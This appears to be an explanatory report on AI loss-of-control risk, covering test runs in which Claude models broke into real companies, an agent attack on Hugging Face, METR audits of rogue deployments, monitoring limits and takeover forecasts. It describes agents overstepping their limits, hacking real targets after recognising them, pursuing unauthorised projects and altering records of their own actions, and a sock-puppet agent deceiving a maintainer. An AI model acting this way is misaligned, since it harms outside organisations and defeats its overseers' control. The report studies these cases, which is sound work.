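In each case, Claude's task was to find a flag by breaking into fictional computers. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

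- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of business data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It used credentials it obtained this way to get further into a security company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers showed the year as 2026.
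- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is mostly fair for Mythos 5 and the research model. They had false information about where they were, and their instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, so it is hard to say which instruction they broke. It is not a fair description of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that nobody set up as a comparison.

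Models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The case of Mythos 5 shows that a model can also mistake real use for a test and do damage because it treats the consequences as unreal. Training models in simulated emergencies could make this mistake more likely.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is very low, but it still produced three break-ins because developers run so many of these tests. Veiga reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

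### Two assessments from before July

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an industry-wide audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR examined whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

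METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This conclusion was a judgment, and METR did not report catching such a deployment in progress. The companies could withdraw without explanation and remove confidential details. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

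The July incident fits this assessment fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they did not begin as a rogue deployment, but hundreds of them then spent days on projects that nobody had authorised. They were not highly robust, because Hugging Face could lock them out and OpenAI could end their runs.

The *International AI Safety Report* was more reassuring in February 2026. According to Veiga's summary, it found "early signs" of some of the abilities that AI systems would need to bring about a loss of control, but judged them too weak in the systems of the time to do so. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

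The July events are consistent with the report's central claim, because it counts something as loss of control only if regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and both companies regained it within days of noticing. The incidents matter more for the separate conditions the report lists. "Early signs" now seems too weak a description of agents that pursued a shared project for days, worked round repeated obstacles and altered records of their own actions. The tendency to act against instructions has also now appeared outside the laboratory, since many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. The developers created the opportunity by running capable hacking agents with fewer safeguards than their customers get.

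These events did not test other abilities on the report's list. The agents put pressure on one another, but they hardly tried to persuade people, and Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its test environment. The February judgment is also dated because it concerned the systems of that time, and OpenAI did not begin the reinforcement learning for the model behind most of the July attack until May or June.

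## Why does control get harder as more work is handed to AI?

People can only control work that they have time to look at and understand. OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but it took eight days to notice that they were attacking another company. Control is becoming harder because agents take on longer tasks, companies run more of them at once, AI speeds up the development of new AI, and firms that check less can undercut firms that check more.

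### Tasks are getting longer

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the July attack. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes the professionals, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete.

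In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about ten work weeks.

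Longer tasks give people fewer chances to step in. If the kitchen wholesaler's manager asks her agent to draft one email, she can read it and correct it. If she asks it to renegotiate every supplier contract, it makes hundreds of choices that build on one another, and some suppliers may have signed before she sees a result. She still has to check the work, because the agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

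METR's older tasks are self-contained and have a clear right answer that a program can check. A two-hour task in this set is one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the company could do in two hours. The November update added more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

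The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

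*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the horizon in real work is far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, meaning that they would succeed at tasks of that length four times out of five. From OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work, he infers horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The benchmark estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. When he instead uses benchmark estimates for the models each company was using, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. If he is even roughly right, people at these companies still have to correct their agents many times a day, and few can yet leave one alone for a week.

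### More actions than people can read

Short tasks can also overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, such as sending a message or changing a file, for a total of 200,000 actions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose also that five of the day's actions are harmful and that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

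| Method | Actions people read | Eight-hour shifts | Chance of catching at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 200,000 | 208 | 100% |
| Random 45% sample | 90,000 | 94 | 95% |
| Random 1% sample | 2,000 | 2 | 5% |
| AI monitor reads everything, people read what it flags | About 1,000 | 1 | Over 99% |

The 1% sample can still catch recurring faults. If the same fault causes five harmful actions every day, reviewers will first see one after about 20 days on average. That is soon enough if the harm is a wrongly worded email. But about 100 harmful actions will have taken place by then, so sampling is a poor defence against anything a company must prevent from happening even once.

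Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, and a reviewer who sees one step in a hundred will rarely notice the pattern. In the cybernetic terms of Chin and colleagues, the reviewers lack requisite variety, meaning that their range of responses is too small to match the range of things the agents can do.

The obvious response is to have AI do the reviewing. The last row of the table assumes an AI monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would catch far more harmful actions than checking a 1% sample and take half as much of people's time, so any company running agents on this scale should use one.

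But the figure of over 99% assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, so that missing one harmful action does not make it more likely to miss the next. If all five actions are of the same kind, and the monitor has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to detect that kind, the chance of catching at least one falls to 90%. A monitor built on the same model as the agents is especially likely to share their blind spots.

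The monitor also has to keep up with the agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that the other was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that upgrades its agents therefore has to test its monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

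### People trust the machine too much

Automated review still leaves the final decision to people, who may rely on the machine's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

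Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

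These studies involved one person and one aid, and good design can reduce the effect, for instance by making people record their own judgment first. Conditions in the monitoring example are worse in one respect, though, because only four or five of the roughly 1,000 alarms the monitor raises each day are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and after a few weeks of false alarms, many people would start dismissing almost all of them with little or no reading.

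### AI speeds up AI research

Oversight is harder when systems change quickly, and developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how much this speeds them up. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

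METR's published evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster leaves plenty of room for doubt. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training does not explain the acceleration.

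Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. There is some reason to trust METR, because it took no payment from Anthropic and was free to say that evidence had been redacted.

A separate experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work where AI helps most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the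 answers.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps two to three times as fast.
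2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold boost, which fits. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and step two is a very simple model. The worry is that the process compounds, as in I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". It may be slowed because new ideas get harder to find and computing power for experiments is short. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

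Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress when it reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) notes that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

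Both statements can be true, because AI could be doing a large share of the work without changing the overall pace if the remaining problems are getting harder or if people's decisions limit the pace. Kavukcuoglu also had four new models to promote, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that he did not claim the process runs on its own. The October finding rests on a measured trend, so it deserves more weight than the interview. Anthropic may be further along, or the two companies' measures may not be comparable.

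Even a twofold speed-up at one company matters for control, because testing does not automatically speed up too, and a warning that arrives months late is less useful when the next model is already in training. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and in May 2026 it still had no figures for several recent models, including GPT-5.5. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks this autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

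### Competition rewards less checking

A company that sees all this could go slower and keep people closely involved. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents pays $200 for each review shift. Reading everything costs about $42,000 a day, while a rival that reads a 1% sample pays about $400. The rival can cut its prices, and its agents never wait for approval.

Whether full review saves a company money depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. If each harmful action costs the company $5,000 and outsiders another $20,000, preventing all five saves the company $25,000 a day. That is less than the reviewers cost, so the company has a financial reason to stop the reviews, even though they prevent $125,000 of harm a day in total. If courts make the company pay for all the damage, full review becomes cheaper than stopping the reviews, though an AI monitor and a few people would be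 cheaper still.

Competition doesn't always favour handing more work to AI. Google's engineers still guide most code changes, presumably because this gives better results. Where mistakes are expensive and customers can see them, careful firms can win business. The pressure to delegate is strongest where checking is slow and costly and the harm from mistakes is rare, delayed or suffered by someone else.

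Law can remove the disadvantage of being careful if it binds all the competitors and inspectors can spot cheating. European lorry firms could save money by letting their drivers rest less, but the law limits driving hours and a tachograph in the cab records them, so a careful firm loses little by obeying. Large buyers can have a similar effect by refusing to deal with suppliers that cannot show who approved what. Neither approach works well if firms can move the work to a country without the rule.

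This problem is harder for states. A military that waits for an officer to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't, and no court can force both to wait. To agree to wait, each government would need a way to verify what the other's systems do. That is much harder than checking a truck's tachograph, because the same computers can run supervised and unsupervised agents. Proposals to slow AI development face the same difficulty.

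### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that these pressures could cost humanity its control without any AI system rebelling. It is the most developed account of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
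2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes organisations to use the substitute, including those whose leaders would prefer not to.
4. People lose bargaining power as organisations stop needing them. A strike achieves little if the company runs without its staff.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can pay for campaigns that change what voters want.
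6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

The paper adds that this could happen without "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, because no single system causes the harm.

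The first and third steps describe familiar forces. The second is a forecast, and the weak results on judgment tasks show that AI has not reached that point. Even if it does, people without jobs are not necessarily powerless. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People would also still own companies, and AI might strengthen ordinary citizens by giving each of them capable legal and accounting help.

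Supporters of the argument can reply that votes and property rights are only effective while officials, judges and soldiers uphold them. People do those jobs now, and a government cannot easily do without their cooperation. If AI did most of this work too, a leader who ignored an election would need fewer people to cooperate.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is doubtful because data centres depend on electricity, chip factories and public permission, and mass unemployment could bring political upheaval that disrupts all three. A slow decline also gives people time to organise while they still have power.

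That makes the last step the weakest. Governments have ended entrenched dependences before, such as when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But substitutes for those chemicals were available, and the substitute for AI would be human skill, which fades without practice. If the wholesaler let its buyers go five years ago, it can't put people back in charge of purchasing within days. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a plausible danger, but a society that keeps enough skilled people to take the work back is much less exposed to it.

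### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic about active loss of control. They argue that AI will probably keep improving, while economic and strategic pressure leads organisations to use it in riskier settings and give it wider permissions. Unless people manage this carefully, society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

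The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to the system's goals. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger, since nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction. They consider it very likely that society would face a loss-of-control threat at some point, and they recommend keeping the vulnerability permanently in check through monitoring, emergency plans and limits on deployment.

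The argument resembles that for any small risk taken repeatedly. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of a trigger, and the conclusion depends heavily on whether it stays constant. If safety work halved the risk each year, starting from 1%, the total risk over all years would never exceed 2%. Airlines, for example, have greatly reduced their accident rates without ruling out malfunctions.

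The number of systems one fault can reach also matters. If one model runs purchasing for thousands of companies and also manages the power grid, a malfunction could harm those companies and the grid at once. Organisations can reduce this vulnerability by withdrawing the model's permissions, but only while they can still manage without it.

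## How likely is a serious loss of control?

Estimates of the chance that AI systems will permanently take control from people range from a few per cent by 2070 to about 50 per cent within three years. No AI system has yet caused a loss of control that people could not reverse, so forecasters cannot estimate the risk from past cases the way insurers do for house fires.

The lack of a serious loss of control so far is weak evidence of safety. About four years have passed since ChatGPT brought language models to the public. Even if the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of avoiding a serious loss of control for those four years would have been one in sixteen. The models of 2022 were also far too weak to take over anything, so their record is a poor guide to the risk from today's models.

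Developers can count smaller incidents, such as the test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, but nobody knows how often such an incident would grow into a large one. Nuclear engineers have seen few meltdowns, so they estimate the risk by multiplying the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. People who estimate the risk from AI often use the same method, but with their own judgments instead of measurements. The results are subjective probabilities, which express how confident someone is. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of how soon AI might cause a catastrophe and no consensus on how likely one is.

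### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk into six premises, all of which would have to come true by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans.

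| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
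| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12.0%** |

The total depends heavily on differences that few people could justify, such as being 40% sure of a premise and not 50%. Lowering the probabilities of the first five premises by ten points each cuts the total to 1.8%, while raising them by ten points each lifts it to 12.0%, almost seven times as much. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

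The answer also depends on what counts as serious. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four premises gives a 13.5% chance that AI systems do at least $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. That much damage would already count as a loss of control on Apollo Research's scale. By Carlsmith's figures, the damage would stop short of permanent disempowerment in 60% of those cases.

The first two premises seem much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies sell agents that can plan, and they are competing to make those agents more capable. Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other figures gives an overall probability of 9.9%.

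Chains of premises like this can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, but six premises at 90% multiply to only 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they can underestimate the later ones. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, even though everyone had reasons to prevent it, then institutions are probably weak or the technical problem is very hard, which makes further failures more likely. A catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises leave out.

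Arguments with many steps can also make a risk look too big. A vivid six-step story draws attention away from the other ways the future could go, and Carlsmith suspected that forecasts of this type are generally wrong. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about such risks, and most of the people he discussed them with were worried too. Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem, since a single step can hide several conditions. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the figures consistent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

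### Christiano's and Hinton's warnings

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent RLHF, which trains models on people's grades, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that AI systems would "call the shots", and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

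A week later, Christiano gave figures for the coming year in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview in which he spoke as a private citizen. The table lists them with other recent estimates, including those of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was resigning from Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton gave his figure in a discussion reported in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and added that such numbers are "just gut feelings".

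| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Next three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Coxon | Human extinction caused by AI | Next ten years | 10% |
| Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Next 20 years | 20% |

These estimates cannot be averaged because they concern different events over different periods. For example, AI could take over without killing everyone, or cause a catastrophe without taking over.

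Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the same year in roughly 30% of cases or more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. He also thinks developers' security is too weak, so if they slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead.

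At the lectures, Christiano argued that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, which came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software, to convince the person maintaining it that the change was reasonable. This case adds evidence about agents' ability to persuade people, which the agents in the July attack had hardly tried to do.

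Christiano's warning carries some weight because he knows the technology well and has moved away from a more hopeful view. But his recent evidence is mostly about how fast AI is improving and how poorly companies protect it. His inference from a superintelligent system to a takeover still depends heavily on his judgment of how such a system would behave.

Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared a person supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. Carlsmith had already pointed out a weakness in such comparisons, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people choose how to build and train AI. He also noted that chimpanzees are much more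 intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

### What forecasts of AI progress can tell us

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced on 10 November that it expected much faster progress than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

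METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues most. They take it to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%. They then kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, and half of these produced a superhuman researcher by February 2027. But a model that has just been so wrong may be wrong in other ways too, and they could not firmly establish why it had failed. Their simpler projections mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

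None of these dates is a forecast of lost control. In Carlsmith's chain, certainty that such systems are coming would raise only the first premise, to 100%, and so increase the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Faster arrival could raise the total more by affecting the later premises, because people would have less time to find and correct failures. Lifland and colleagues separately judge that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher.

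Forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach this level. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. In February, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

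Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares their predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

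- **Hard mathematics:** Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. It reached 94% by September.
- **Longer tasks:** Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon, at 80% reliability on METR's tasks, by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- **Revenue:** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.
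- **Jobs and economic output:** Most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and they were right.

AI researchers have also forecast AI progress poorly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers' answers about catastrophe call for at least as much caution, because building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

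Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who relies on AI staying weak for decades, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over. The misses are not independent, since many came from doubting that a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. They also concern what AI can do, so they are little evidence of what it will pursue or whether people can stop it. The one forecast in the list about effects on the wider world proved accurate, which fits the sceptics' view.

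### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

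Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative but expect how fast people and organisations change to limit its effects more than progress in capability does.

Slow adoption gives sceptics a serious argument that a loss of control is unlikely. However clever a model is, it can't run a hospital or a power grid until the organisation in charge has bought it, connected it and given it permissions. That organisation also has to answer to regulators and insurers, so this usually takes years. In the meantime the model makes small mistakes, and its owners correct them or withdraw it. If a model can gain power only through the permissions people give it, even a misaligned one that is superhuman at mathematics may cause no more than expense and inconvenience.

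The steady figures for jobs and output support this. Even a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030 agrees, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that models lack some basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive in real jobs.

Better test scores do not refute the argument, because it never depended on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, this year's mathematical results are no reason to abandon that view.

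The argument is weakest where organisations adopt AI quickly, and AI companies adopt it fastest. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google, so a misaligned model could gain influence there long before hospitals trusted it. Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss this possibility. They want evidence on the prospects of AI improving itself, and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one.

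Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is sceptical for a different reason. He has argued since at least 2022 that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that better systems will plan their actions to satisfy objectives that engineers build in. In his design, training cannot alter the most basic of these objectives. The design would remove one problem with today's models, which is that nobody writes down their goals. But engineers would still have to write the right objectives, a difficulty Norbert Wiener described in 1960. The design would also offer no protection if companies reached dangerous capabilities with the current kind of model first.

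### The questions that divide the experts

If we treat Carlsmith's first two premises as settled, most of the disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth. Someone who gives each of these three a probability of 22% gets an overall probability of about 1%, while someone who gives each 80% gets 49%. People can therefore disagree widely about the overall probability without holding an extreme view on any single premise.

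Researchers disagree about whether misalignment will persist in more capable systems. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ on how much it matters that today's models mostly behave well. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might substantially reduce the problem, and Anthropic's success in reducing ten measurable faults in small models supports this view. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the question hard to settle by testing.

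The experts also disagree about whether a capable system could turn its abilities into lasting power. The normal-technology argument applies best to power that people hand over, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took access that nobody there had given them. They lost it once Hugging Face acted, and keeping power while people try to take it back is much harder than breaking in. Carlsmith suggests that a more capable system might get people to help it by paying, persuading or threatening them. In his second lecture, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said it could also set people with conflicting goals against each other. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if agents kept control of something valuable for months after its owners tried to remove them.

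The likelihood also depends on whether warnings come in time and whether people act on them. Carlsmith expected a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, and he expected people to respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. He noted that accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But efforts to correct problems could fail if AI improves too quickly, if careful companies lose out to reckless ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until resistance is worth the risk. Christiano adds that when a government finally tried to shut down an AI system, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

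The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. The warnings came while people could still stop the agents, as Carlsmith had hoped. But OpenAI did not act on the signs its own staff had seen weeks before the attack.

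## What are the companies that build AI expected to do?

Developers have written most of their own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release or keep building. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks were a foundation for new rules in the European Union, California and New York. Those rules mostly require a developer to describe how it will manage severe risks and then do what it described, so their effect depends heavily on what the company chose to write.

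### How a safety framework works

A framework names a danger and sets a threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious. It also sets out a test for whether a model has reached the threshold and the safeguards the developer should have in place if it has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are not good enough.

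Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, applies these steps to AI that does AI research:

1. The danger is that AI speeds up its own development so much that every other threat arrives before people are ready.
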